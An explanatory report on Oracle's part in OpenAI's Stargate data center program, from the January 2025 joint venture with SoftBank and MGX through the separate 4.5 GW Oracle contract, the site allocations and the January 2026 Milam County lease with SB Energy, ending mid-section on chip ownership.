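# Oracle's role in Stargate: from a joint venture with SoftBank and OpenAI to separate contracts

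## The January 2025 plan and Oracle's part in it

Stargate is a program to build data centers for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. An AI data center is a campus of large buildings full of specialized chips that train and run AI models, and it can draw as much electricity as a city. The program began in January 2025 as a joint venture, Stargate LLC, with four backers: OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the American software and cloud computing company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. The joint venture soon stalled. OpenAI made separate contracts with Oracle and SoftBank instead, and since July 2025 it has used the name "Stargate" for all its data center partnerships, whoever pays for them.

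### The announcement

Donald Trump presented the plan at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle beside him. *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* (Nolan, 2025) explains that the initial capital was private. Trump promised to issue emergency declarations to speed up the work.

According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and to begin deploying $100 billion of it "immediately". SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, and Son became chairman. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), this meant SoftBank would raise the debt and OpenAI would run the business day to day. The remaining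 $400 billion would come from existing investors, new ones and lenders.

Oracle had two roles in this plan. It was one of the four equity funders, which put in capital and own a share of the company. It was also one of five "key initial technology partners", along with OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia and Arm. Only Oracle and OpenAI were on both lists. Oracle led neither the finance nor the operations, though the partners said that Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI would "closely collaborate to build and operate this computing system". Only SoftBank and OpenAI are named as issuers of the statement on SoftBank's site, SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). Investors still liked Oracle's position, and its shares closed 7% higher that day, Nolan reported.

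It is uncertain how much the four had agreed by then. A few days before the inauguration, Altman told Trump by telephone that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal, according to people familiar with the call cited by The Japan Times (2025). But in their January statement the partners said they were still looking for sites "as we finalize definitive agreements". Definitive agreements are the binding contracts that follow an outline deal, so some important contracts were evidently still unsigned.

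The January text also has no figure for electrical power, the usual measure of a data center's size. One gigawatt (GW), the standard unit, could supply roughly 750,000 American homes. When the partners announced further sites in September 2025, in a statement that SoftBank published, they added a power figure, describing the original pledge as a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment".

### The reported stakes

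The partners did not publish their shares in the company either. The figures in circulation come from The Information, a technology news site, which reported what Altman had told colleagues the day after the announcement. According to the report, OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion. OpenAI would hold about 40% of the venture, which would act as a kind of extension of OpenAI. Altman's remarks implied that SoftBank would also hold 40%.

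The usual figure for Oracle and MGX is about $7 billion each, but the trade publication Data Center Dynamics read the same report as $7 billion from the two combined. If $19 billion bought 40%, total equity was $47.5 billion, which leaves $9.5 billion for Oracle and MGX together and fits neither version exactly. Oracle was a minority investor on either reading. It would have owned about 13% of the company if it put in $7 billion, or about 8% if it split that amount evenly with MGX.

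Even the higher figures add up to only $52 billion of equity, about half of the $100 billion the company planned to deploy immediately. Most of the rest would have to be debt, and SoftBank was responsible for finding lenders.

### Who does what at Abilene

According to the January statement, construction was already "underway, starting in Texas". The site was a campus in Abilene, in west Texas, and it shows how many separate businesses can be involved in one data center.

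| Role | What the company in that role does | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the campus and usually leases it out | Crusoe |
| Building owner | Puts up the capital for the buildings and collects the rent | A joint venture of Crusoe, funds of the asset manager Blue Owl Capital, and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Lender | Finances construction | Lenders in a loan that JPMorgan Chase arranged |
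| Tenant | Leases the buildings for a long term | Oracle |
| Hardware owner | Buys the chips and servers inside | Oracle |
| User | Pays for computing on those chips | OpenAI |

Oracle runs the servers through its cloud computing business, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI). OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the owners of the buildings, and the owners repay their lenders. Oracle profits if OpenAI's payments exceed the cost of the rent, the chips and running the servers. It also bears the risk that OpenAI stops paying, because it would still owe the rent and own the chips.

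Plans for the Abilene site began well before January 2025. Developers first intended it for cryptocurrency mining, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*. The Information, quoted at length in Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*, reported that Elon Musk then discussed the site with Oracle and Crusoe as a data center for his AI company, xAI, under the code name Project Ludicrous. It also reported that Musk decided to build elsewhere, and that Oracle and Crusoe developed Abilene for OpenAI instead from June 2024. Siegler described Stargate as a re-bundling of a number of old announcements in more expensive packaging.

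The developer's records support the early date. Construction of the first two buildings began in June 2024, according to Crusoe (2025). That October, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund them. The buildings would have 206 megawatts (0.206 gigawatts) of capacity and hold up to 100,000 graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A single "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" had already signed a long-term lease for all of the capacity. Crusoe did not name the tenant, but Data Center Dynamics noted that earlier reports had identified it as Oracle.

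The construction loan was $2.3 billion, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised on it. The firm wrongly described Stargate as a "federal government initiative", an understandable mistake because the president had announced the project from the White House that month.

In May 2025 the same three investors expanded their joint venture to $15 billion, to pay for eight buildings totaling 1.2 GW. Work on the six additional buildings had begun in March, and Crusoe expected to power them up in mid-2026. By March 2026 Crusoe had finished two buildings and was due to complete the other six by the year's end, O'Brien reported, and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the campus further.

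The chips for the Abilene data center cost far more than the buildings. Oracle was to spend about $40 billion on roughly 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and rent the computing power to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*, which cites the Financial Times. That is more than five times the largest reported figure for Oracle's stake in Stargate LLC and about twice what SoftBank reportedly committed to the venture. The Decoder also reported that Stargate LLC had no financial involvement in the site.

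Stargate neither owned nor paid for its first data center, and it had no other. Ten days after the White House event, OpenAI updated the announcement to request proposals for land and power and to seek architects and engineers to design sites. Oracle, by contrast, had a lease, a developer at work and a customer.

### Why OpenAI could buy from Oracle

Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing infrastructure since 2019, as Axios noted, and the two companies had once meant to build Stargate together. In 2023 they discussed a supercomputer that would cost about $100 billion and might be ready by around 2030. Microsoft's employees called it Mercury and OpenAI's called it Stargate, after the 1994 film, according to the reporting that Siegler quotes.

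OpenAI wanted capacity sooner than Microsoft was supplying it. Data Center Dynamics reported in October 2024 that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had told shareholders Microsoft was moving too slowly. In a later article on the pact with Oracle, The Information wrote that Altman's two main problems at the end of 2024 were Musk, who was suing OpenAI and had grown close to Trump, and the shortage of servers from Microsoft.

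While Microsoft's exclusivity lasted, Oracle could serve OpenAI only through Microsoft. Oracle (2024) announced in June 2024 that OpenAI would use OCI and presented the deal as an extension of Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Data Center Dynamics explained that Microsoft would technically rent the servers at Abilene and pass them on to OpenAI, so it could still call itself the exclusive provider. By October, OpenAI was in talks to rent the entire campus.

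On the day of the Stargate announcement, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI use another provider only if Microsoft declined the business (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training models. It kept other privileges, including exclusive hosting of the API through which outside software uses OpenAI's models. GeekWire observed that the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025, in a new agreement that committed OpenAI to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services.

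Oracle could now sell to OpenAI without going through Microsoft. Such sales did not require Stargate LLC either, and Oracle and OpenAI later agreed on a 4.5 GW contract outside it.

### The dispute over the money

Musk attacked the plan within a day. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on X, adding that "SoftBank has well under $10B secured", according to *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas* (2025). Altman replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the site, which was already under construction.

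Musk had personal and commercial reasons to criticize Stargate. He had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with Altman, ran a competing company, and had once considered Abilene for himself. He was also advising Trump at the time, but learned the details of Stargate from television, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. Trump dismissed his criticism, saying, "He hates one of the people in the deal." Ellison, who had known Trump for years, had vouched for Altman with the new administration, so Oracle's help to OpenAI was political as well as technical.

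The objection still had merit. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that OpenAI had raised only about $20 billion in its history, part of it in cloud credits, and was thought to be losing money. It would probably have to sell shares or borrow to pay its own $19 billion. Two days after the announcement, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* that Musk and Altman were both partly right, because SoftBank had nowhere near the money required but the Texas cluster was under construction. They considered only the first phase certain, and it made up just part of the first $100 billion.

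Altman's answer was true but did not address Musk's question about SoftBank's money. He pointed to the Abilene building site, which Blue Owl, its partners and their lenders were paying for, relying on a lease to Oracle. Progress there was good evidence that OpenAI could get data centers built through Oracle, but not that SoftBank could finance the other several hundred billion dollars.

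## February to August 2025: the joint venture stalls and OpenAI contracts with Oracle

SoftBank was responsible for finding lenders for Stargate, and by spring it was struggling. Bloomberg reported in May that volatile markets, uncertainty about US trade policy and doubts about how to value AI hardware had slowed some of the talks, according to Telecom Live's *SoftBank concedes Stargate Project with OpenAI needs more time*. SoftBank was also raising money to buy shares in OpenAI, a separate commitment of up to $30 billion. It had paid $7.5 billion in April and expected to pay the other $22.5 billion in December.

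Oracle gave the first public sign that the Stargate company was not yet in place. On Oracle's June 11 earnings call, an analyst asked whether its forecast of more than 70% growth in cloud infrastructure included Stargate. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said, "Stargate is not formed yet," according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*. She added that Oracle already had a small amount of business with OpenAI, which would grow. Ellison then said that if Stargate turned out as advertised, Oracle had understated the growth of its signed contracts, so Oracle's forecasts did not depend on the full January plan.

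Less than three weeks later, on June 30, Oracle disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year. The filing did not name the customer, but SiliconANGLE (2025) described OpenAI as the most likely one.

### The Wall Street Journal report

On July 21 the Wall Street Journal reported that Stargate had completed no data center deals in the six months since the White House event. The partners now aimed to build one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio, instead of deploying $100 billion immediately. The blog Climateer Investing (2025) reposted much of the article, *SoftBank and OpenAI's $500 Billion AI Project Struggles to Get Off Ground*.

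People familiar with the matter told the Journal that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over crucial terms, including where to build. One dispute was over how many of the data centers should go on sites tied to SB Energy, an energy developer that SoftBank backs. SoftBank had an interest in using those sites because a company in its own group could profit from developing them. Six months after the announcement, there was still no binding agreement on what MGX and Oracle, a founding backer, would do, according to The Decoder's summary of the article.

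The name was another complication, because public filings showed that SoftBank held the Stargate trademark, but Altman was using the name for projects that SoftBank was not financing. Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank* identifies two of them, both in Texas: the Abilene campus and a data center in Denton that OpenAI had agreed in March to use.

SoftBank and OpenAI did not concede any of this, and told the Journal in a joint statement that they were advancing projects in several states and "moving at hyperscale and speed". Speaking by video at a SoftBank event the week before, Altman had called the relationship a "wonderful partnership" and given an initial goal of building 10 GW of data centers together. The trademark filings are public, but the Journal's account of the disputes and the reduced goal rests on unnamed sources.

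### The 4.5 GW contract

The next day, OpenAI announced in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) that the two companies had agreed to develop an additional 4.5 GW of capacity in the United States. Together with Abilene, this would bring the total under development to more than 5 GW, with over two million chips. OpenAI also reported that Oracle had begun delivering Nvidia GB200 racks to Abilene in June and that OpenAI's researchers were already running early workloads on them.

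OpenAI did not name the new sites. The states under consideration included Texas, Michigan, Wisconsin and Wyoming, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in Siegler's *'Stargate' Gazing*. OpenAI told Bloomberg that SoftBank was not financing any of the new capacity.

Oracle took over much of the financial role that the January plan had given to SoftBank. In *OpenAI's Stargate has been a chaotic mess*, Keegan writes that Oracle borrows the money and leases the capacity to OpenAI. This is slightly too simple, because Oracle usually rents its buildings, as it does at Abilene. Catz said on the June call that Oracle's capital spending goes mostly on equipment.

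Oracle and OpenAI reportedly share the extra cost if delays or overruns make a site more expensive, and both benefit if it costs less than planned. The Information disclosed this arrangement in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The arrangement limits Oracle's risk, because under an ordinary fixed-price cloud contract Oracle would bear the overruns alone, though it would also keep the savings. The companies have not published the proportions, so it is hard to tell how much protection Oracle has. The arrangement also would not help Oracle if OpenAI could not pay for the finished capacity.

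### The price

The Journal reported two prices for what appears to be the same contract. In July it reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle more than $30 billion a year, starting within three years. In September it reported a price of $300 billion over about five years, an average of $60 billion a year. Both articles put the capacity at 4.5 GW. OpenAI confirmed the $300 billion figure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025), and two weeks later OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank used it in a joint announcement.

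| Date (2025) | Where the figure comes from | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | Oracle's regulatory filing, customer unnamed | More than $30 billion a year | From Oracle's fiscal 2028 |
| July 21 | The Wall Street Journal | More than $30 billion a year | Starting within three years |
| September 10 | The Wall Street Journal | $300 billion | About five years, from 2027 |
| September 23 | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank | "Exceeds $300 billion" | "Over the next five years" |

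The capacity is the same, so a difference in scope does not obviously explain the gap. If anything, the September announcement was less definite about capacity, giving it as "up to" 4.5 GW.

A gradual increase in payments is more plausible. Fierce Network's *Oracle's massive OpenAI deal raises equally big questions* points out that Oracle's fiscal 2028 begins in June 2027, which matches the 2027 start date. The $30 billion could therefore be the first year's revenue, when only some of the data centers would be running. Payments that began at $30 billion and rose by $15 billion a year would reach $90 billion in the fifth year and add up to $300 billion.

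Oracle also forecast a steep rise in its cloud infrastructure revenue, from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $32 billion in 2027, $73 billion in 2028, $114 billion in 2029 and $144 billion in 2030, according to Zitron's *Oracle and OpenAI Are Full Of Crap*. The increase of $41 billion between 2027 and 2028 is large enough to include a new contract worth $30 billion in its first year. But the forecasts cover other customers too, and neither Oracle nor OpenAI appears to have published a payment schedule, so the gap remains unexplained. The September announcement is also hard to reconcile with the contract's start date, because "the next five years", taken literally, would end in September 2030, little more than three years after the contract starts.

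The sums were far beyond OpenAI's means at the time on any schedule. TechSpot put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $10 billion and noted that the company had told investors it did not expect a profit until 2029. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that investors' confusion was "very understandable", according to Fortune (2025). Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, considered the contract impossible for either side to fulfill, doubting that OpenAI could find the money and that Oracle could build the data centers in time.

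### A new meaning for "Stargate"

In its July 22 post OpenAI also redefined Stargate. In January the partners had described it as a new company that would invest $500 billion. Now OpenAI called it "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform", which covered its data center partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. It also covered foreign investment in US infrastructure through its OpenAI for Countries program, and some of the cloud services Microsoft provided.

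The new definition made the Oracle contract part of Stargate whether or not the joint venture was involved. It also let OpenAI count Oracle's capacity toward the January pledge, which OpenAI restated as $500 billion for 10 GW, although the original announcement had no power figure. On that basis, OpenAI said it expected to exceed the pledge.

OpenAI had less to report about SoftBank. It praised the partnership's "strong momentum" but described only site assessments and work on data center design. Siegler thought the post seemed intended to refute the Journal's article but supported it instead. He also noticed that the post did not mention MGX, one of the four original funders.

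### SoftBank's explanation

SoftBank acknowledged the delay on August 7, when it reported its quarterly results. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, told reporters the project was "taking a little longer than our initial timeline" and that he wanted to speed it up (Bridge, 2025, *SoftBank Group swings to profit in first quarter, Stargate timeline delayed*). Goto said SoftBank still aimed to build $500 billion of data centers over four years and that Japanese and American banks had responded well.

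SoftBank Group's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025) records the reasons Goto gave for the delay on an investor call that day. Goto said that choosing sites was taking a long time and that the many parties involved still had matters to discuss. SoftBank and OpenAI had also prepared separate lists of possible sites and had to agree on which to put first. His remarks support part of the Journal's account on the record, though he described a coordination problem and did not mention a quarrel.

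SoftBank also wanted the first project to serve as a model for later ones. Goto told reporters at the briefing that the company was deliberately taking time over it because later loans could follow the same pattern, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025). This made sense for financing 20 or 30 similar projects, but it did little for a customer that needed computing power quickly.

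SoftBank had spent little on Stargate by then. An analyst asked about 96.3 billion yen in its accounts, roughly $655 million at the exchange rate in Bridge's article. Goto replied that most of it was for Stargate and was a relatively small sum to start the project. Even the whole amount was less than 4% of the $19 billion SoftBank had reportedly agreed to commit.

Investors on the call were unsure how the Oracle contract related to Stargate. One asked whether the Stargate company would buy the chips itself or leave that to Oracle. Goto replied that SoftBank expected everything, including the chips, to be handled within Stargate. He said of Oracle and OpenAI's separate projects, "we view those as distinct from Stargate". Later in the call he was less definite, saying SoftBank had not yet resolved whether deals it was not involved in belonged to Stargate.

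Oracle would have had a smaller role in the company Goto described. At Abilene, Oracle owned the chips and rented out their computing power, which was the business it wanted from OpenAI. If Stargate bought the chips, Oracle could still invest in the company and perhaps operate its servers, but Stargate would own the most expensive equipment. The direct contract with OpenAI let Oracle keep the rental business. Goto said he had no particular concerns about OpenAI using other suppliers, because its needs were too large for SoftBank to meet alone.

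### The attempt to build without partners

In February 2026, Anissa Gardizy of The Information gave a fuller explanation of the stall in *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*. According to The Decoder's summary, three people involved in the joint venture, which they called a "shelved idea", told her that it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued over their responsibilities and the structure of the partnership. In a newsletter that week, Gardizy wrote that people in the industry, and even inside OpenAI, had a running joke that Stargate was more of a "vibe" than a master plan.

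OpenAI had meanwhile tried to build its own data centers, which would have made it less dependent on cloud companies and might have cost less in the long run. After the January announcement, its employees searched the country for sites that could support campuses of 0.8 to 1.2 GW, with much of the power available in 2026 and 2027. Executives also discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*.

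The obstacle was financing, though summaries of The Information's article differ on how severe it was. The Decoder wrote that lenders would not back such large projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Tom's Hardware wrote that OpenAI could have borrowed, but only at a significant premium, and that lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

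Lenders prefer a creditworthy tenant because they expect the rent to repay the construction loan. With Oracle as the tenant, they depended on a large, profitable company instead of OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year. Oracle's credit was therefore at least as important to the arrangement as its technology.

OpenAI then returned to its Stargate partners and negotiated with them separately. It reached an agreement with Oracle in July 2025 and later agreed with SoftBank on a site in Milam County, Texas.

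OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment on the article, so its account of the lenders' response and the struggle for control rests on unnamed sources. The many later summaries all draw on the same reporting and do not independently confirm it. But the account fits what executives have said in public. Catz had described Stargate as unformed, and Goto had acknowledged that SoftBank and OpenAI had competing lists of sites. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at Davos in January 2026 that the company was deliberately working with partners to protect its balance sheet.

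### Whether the contract advanced Stargate or replaced it

OpenAI presented the Oracle contract as a major advance for Stargate. That claim is reasonable if Stargate's purpose was to supply OpenAI with computing power, since Oracle was one of the original partners and the contract's 4.5 GW is almost half of Stargate's 10 GW target. SoftBank later accepted OpenAI's use of the name. On September 23, it joined OpenAI and Oracle in an announcement that described Stargate as OpenAI's platform and included the Oracle contract in it. This settled in practice the question Goto had left open in August.

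Critics argued that OpenAI had redefined Stargate because the original plan had failed. Siegler wrote that OpenAI had shifted the goalposts and that Stargate "still only exists in name". The terms of the contract mostly support this view. The January plan was for a jointly owned company, with SoftBank in charge of its finances. In July, OpenAI became Oracle's customer, Oracle took on the financing, and the joint venture had no evident part in the deal. Similar arrangements were in place at Abilene before Stargate LLC existed, so the contract is better understood as an expansion of Oracle's earlier business with OpenAI than as the joint venture's first success.

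In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's deal with Oracle had not quite replaced the joint venture. SoftBank had not abandoned the venture, and in August it expected to begin "concrete" negotiations over a first site soon, but OpenAI no longer had to wait for it.

The new approach fell short of its target even by OpenAI's preferred measure. OpenAI had wanted Oracle and SoftBank to commit by the end of 2025 to 10 GW of capacity, to be delivered over the following three years. In September the partners said they were on "a clear path" to securing the full amount by then, ahead of schedule. OpenAI secured only about 7.5 GW, according to Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*. Far less was in operation. OpenAI put its computing capacity in 2025 at roughly 1.9 GW, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing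 Falters*. To meet its needs, OpenAI also made deals with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, and the chip companies AMD and Cerebras.

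## September 2025 to January 2026: how the sites were divided

On September 23, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new data center sites, divided between Oracle and SoftBank. Oracle took the sites in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and a third whose location the companies gave only as "the Midwest". SoftBank and OpenAI would jointly develop the sites in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. In October, an update to the joint announcement placed the Midwest site in Wisconsin, where Oracle would work with the developer Vantage Data Centers. That campus is in Port Washington, just north of Milwaukee. Oracle's group of sites later gained a campus in Saline Township, Michigan.

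The three companies said they had chosen the sites together. They had reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states, according to SoftBank's copy of the announcement. But each new site went to either Oracle or SoftBank, and none went to Stargate LLC. Oracle developed its sites under its 4.5 GW contract with OpenAI. SoftBank had no comparable contract yet and was still negotiating with OpenAI over Milam County.

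Oracle (2025) described its sites in a fact sheet that is headed "Confidential – Oracle Internal" but is available on the website of Jodey Arrington, a Texas congressman. The campus in Shackelford County, Texas, would have ten buildings, and the one in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, would have four. On-site gas-fired plants would power both. Oracle expected the New Mexico project to bring up to $165 billion of private investment over its lifetime.

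### Who is responsible for each site

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centers through satellite images and public records, surveyed all seven sites in April 2026. The table combines its findings with the companies' announcements. Capacities are hard to compare because some companies report IT power, which covers only the computers, and others report facility power, which also includes cooling and other loads. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts them all to facility power.

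| Site | Developer | Building owner | Hardware owner | User | Announced capacity | Facility power, Epoch AI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.2 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Not named | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.4 GW of IT power | 2.0 GW |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Not named | Oracle | OpenAI | Part of Oracle's combined figure | 2.2 GW |
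| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Not named | Oracle | OpenAI | Part of Oracle's combined figure | 1.3 GW |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Not named | Oracle | OpenAI | Not in the September announcement | 1.4 GW |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SB Energy | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | 1.2 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Not named | Probably SoftBank | OpenAI | 1.5 GW together with Milam County | Under 0.3 GW |

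"Not named" means neither Oracle's fact sheet nor Epoch AI identifies an owner, though loan documents or local records may. The developers may own some of these buildings, but the Abilene joint venture shows that a developer's name is not enough to identify the landlord.

### The capacity arithmetic

The joint announcement is ambiguous about how much capacity Oracle's new sites would provide. It attributes "over 5.5 gigawatts" to the three new sites and a possible 0.6 GW expansion near Abilene. Taken literally, that figure excludes the original Abilene campus, but Oracle's fact sheet gives the same figure for the three new sites, the expansion and the original campus combined.

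Only Oracle's version fits the total. The companies said that Stargate now had "nearly 7 gigawatts" of planned capacity, including Abilene, the five new sites and some projects with CoreWeave. SoftBank's two sites could supply 1.5 GW of this within 18 months. The two readings give these sums, before any allowance for CoreWeave:

- If the 5.5 GW excludes Abilene: 5.5 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 8.2 GW.
- If the 5.5 GW includes Abilene: 5.5 + 1.5 = 7.0 GW.

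The July contract also supports Oracle's version. Adding its 4.5 GW to Abilene's 1.2 GW gives 5.7 GW, which is indeed "over 5.5".

The figures still don't quite add up, because "over 5.5" GW plus 1.5 GW should come to slightly more than 7 GW, with nothing left for CoreWeave. The companies may have left the Abilene expansion out of the total, since they called it only "potential". In that case Oracle's sites would provide about 4.9 GW and SoftBank's 1.5 GW, for a sum of 6.4 GW, leaving roughly half a gigawatt for CoreWeave.

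SoftBank's 1.5 GW was about a fifth of the planned total but nearly 30% of the capacity at the five new sites. Oracle's three new sites accounted for about 3.7 GW, the amount left after subtracting Abilene and its expansion from 5.5 GW.

SoftBank's share is smaller in Epoch AI's later survey, at about 15% of the total. Oracle's five sites add up to 8.1 GW and SoftBank's two to less than 1.5 GW. The addition of Michigan explains part of the change. Different measures of power probably explain some of the rest, since Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power for Shackelford County, while Epoch AI's table lists 2 GW of facility power.

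### The dispute over Milam County

OpenAI and SoftBank announced the Milam County site before settling who would control it. The September announcement described SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed energy developer, as the provider of "powered infrastructure" for the site but did not specify who would own the data center.

OpenAI had hoped that Milam County would be the first data center it built for itself, according to Tom's Hardware. SoftBank wanted to develop the site and own it outright. OpenAI's team traveled to Japan several times in September and October to negotiate with Son, and some sessions reportedly lasted hours. The two sides agreed only after a very long session at SoftBank's Tokyo headquarters, according to 3DTested's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. Both articles retell The Information's account.

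Work at the site began before the outcome was decided. Land clearing started on September 27, four days after the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026).

Under the compromise, SoftBank would develop and own the site through SB Energy, while OpenAI would take a long lease and control the design. Each side had reason to settle. OpenAI could not borrow on good terms on its own, as its search for sites earlier that year had shown. SoftBank needed a customer for the data center, and it was already one of OpenAI's largest investors.

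### The January 2026 terms

The companies published the main terms on January 9, 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), they were as follows:

- OpenAI signed a lease for 1.2 GW of data center capacity.
- OpenAI selected SB Energy to build and operate the Milam County campus.
- OpenAI and SoftBank Group each invested $500 million in SB Energy.
- The three companies formed a "non-exclusive preferred partnership" to combine OpenAI's data center design with SB Energy's construction and energy business. Each remained free to work with others.
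- SB Energy agreed to become a major customer of OpenAI, using its models and giving ChatGPT to employees.

Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised SoftBank, also describes the lease as an agreement between OpenAI and SB Energy. The lease was a bilateral contract like Oracle's, although the companies presented it as part of Stargate.

The $1 billion went into SB Energy itself, to support the company's growth as a developer. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026), SB Energy began as a developer of renewable power and energy storage and had only recently moved into data centers. It had also raised $800 million from funds managed by the investment firm Ares. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the Milam County campus at $32.5 billion, so most of the money for it had to come from elsewhere.

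In its filings for a stock market listing later in 2026, SB Energy gave Milam County's capacity as 753 megawatts of IT power, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). The 1.2 GW given for the lease in the January announcement is therefore probably facility power, which would mean that cooling and other loads add about 60% to the power the computers use. Epoch AI assumed that they add 40% and estimated 857 megawatts of IT power for the same site.

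SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to acquire shares on preset terms, as part of an incentive package for becoming Milam County's anchor tenant. The January announcement did not mention them. The warrants were worth an estimated $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them that month, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026). That is about seven times what OpenAI invested in the company. SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount to its tenant and will deduct their cost from its lease revenue over the term.

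Some of OpenAI's warrants become available when SB Energy completes its stock market listing, and others only if SB Energy reaches certain market values, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026). SB Energy must also buy at least $50 million from OpenAI through 2028, according to the same filing. OpenAI was now SB Energy's shareholder and supplier as well as its tenant. Bloomberg noted that such interconnected deals were raising concerns about the fallout if demand for AI proved weaker than expected.

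### What OpenAI controls at Milam County

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI controls the design of the computing cluster's architecture, the cooling, the rack configuration, and the power infrastructure. Cluster architecture includes how many chips work as one unit and how they are connected. These design choices affect which chips the building can hold and how efficiently they can train a large model, so controlling them gave OpenAI much of what it would have wanted from owning the site.

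The companies' wording is less definite. They refer to "OpenAI's first-party data center design", meaning one OpenAI developed itself, but they also credit OpenAI and SB Energy jointly with designing the campus to use little water. The claim that OpenAI has control comes from The Information's unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware concludes that OpenAI has design authority over every campus it occupies, but the Milam County terms cannot establish this for Oracle's sites.

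On an Oracle campus, OpenAI buys computing from Oracle as a cloud provider. In Milam County, OpenAI is the tenant, as Oracle is at Abilene. SB Energy provides a building with power and cooling, and the servers are a separate expense.

Oracle's cloud contract costs about four times as much per gigawatt as a lease on Cosmos, a small SB Energy data center in Austin. SB Energy has leased Cosmos to a SoftBank affiliate for about $2.5 billion over 15 years, according to its pre-listing prospectus, quoted in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026). Cosmos has 50 megawatts of IT power, so the rent is about $3.3 billion a year per gigawatt. Oracle's contract averages $60 billion a year for 4.5 GW, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. The comparison is rough, because Cosmos is small and Oracle may measure its gigawatts differently, but most of the gap is probably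 due to the cloud contract including chips and the work of running them.

At Milam County, OpenAI rents directly from SB Energy, without a cloud company as intermediary, so if OpenAI stopped paying, SB Energy and its lenders would bear the loss rather than Oracle. According to TechRepublic, SB Energy warns investors that it depends substantially on OpenAI and that a decline in OpenAI's finances could seriously harm it. OpenAI gained more influence over the design at Milam County, but the project lacked the backing of Oracle's credit, which lenders had preferred to OpenAI's.

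### Who owns the chips at Milam County

Chips can cost far more than the buildings that hold them, as at Abilene, so SoftBank's spending at Milam County depends heavily on whether it is also paying for the hardware or only for the campus.

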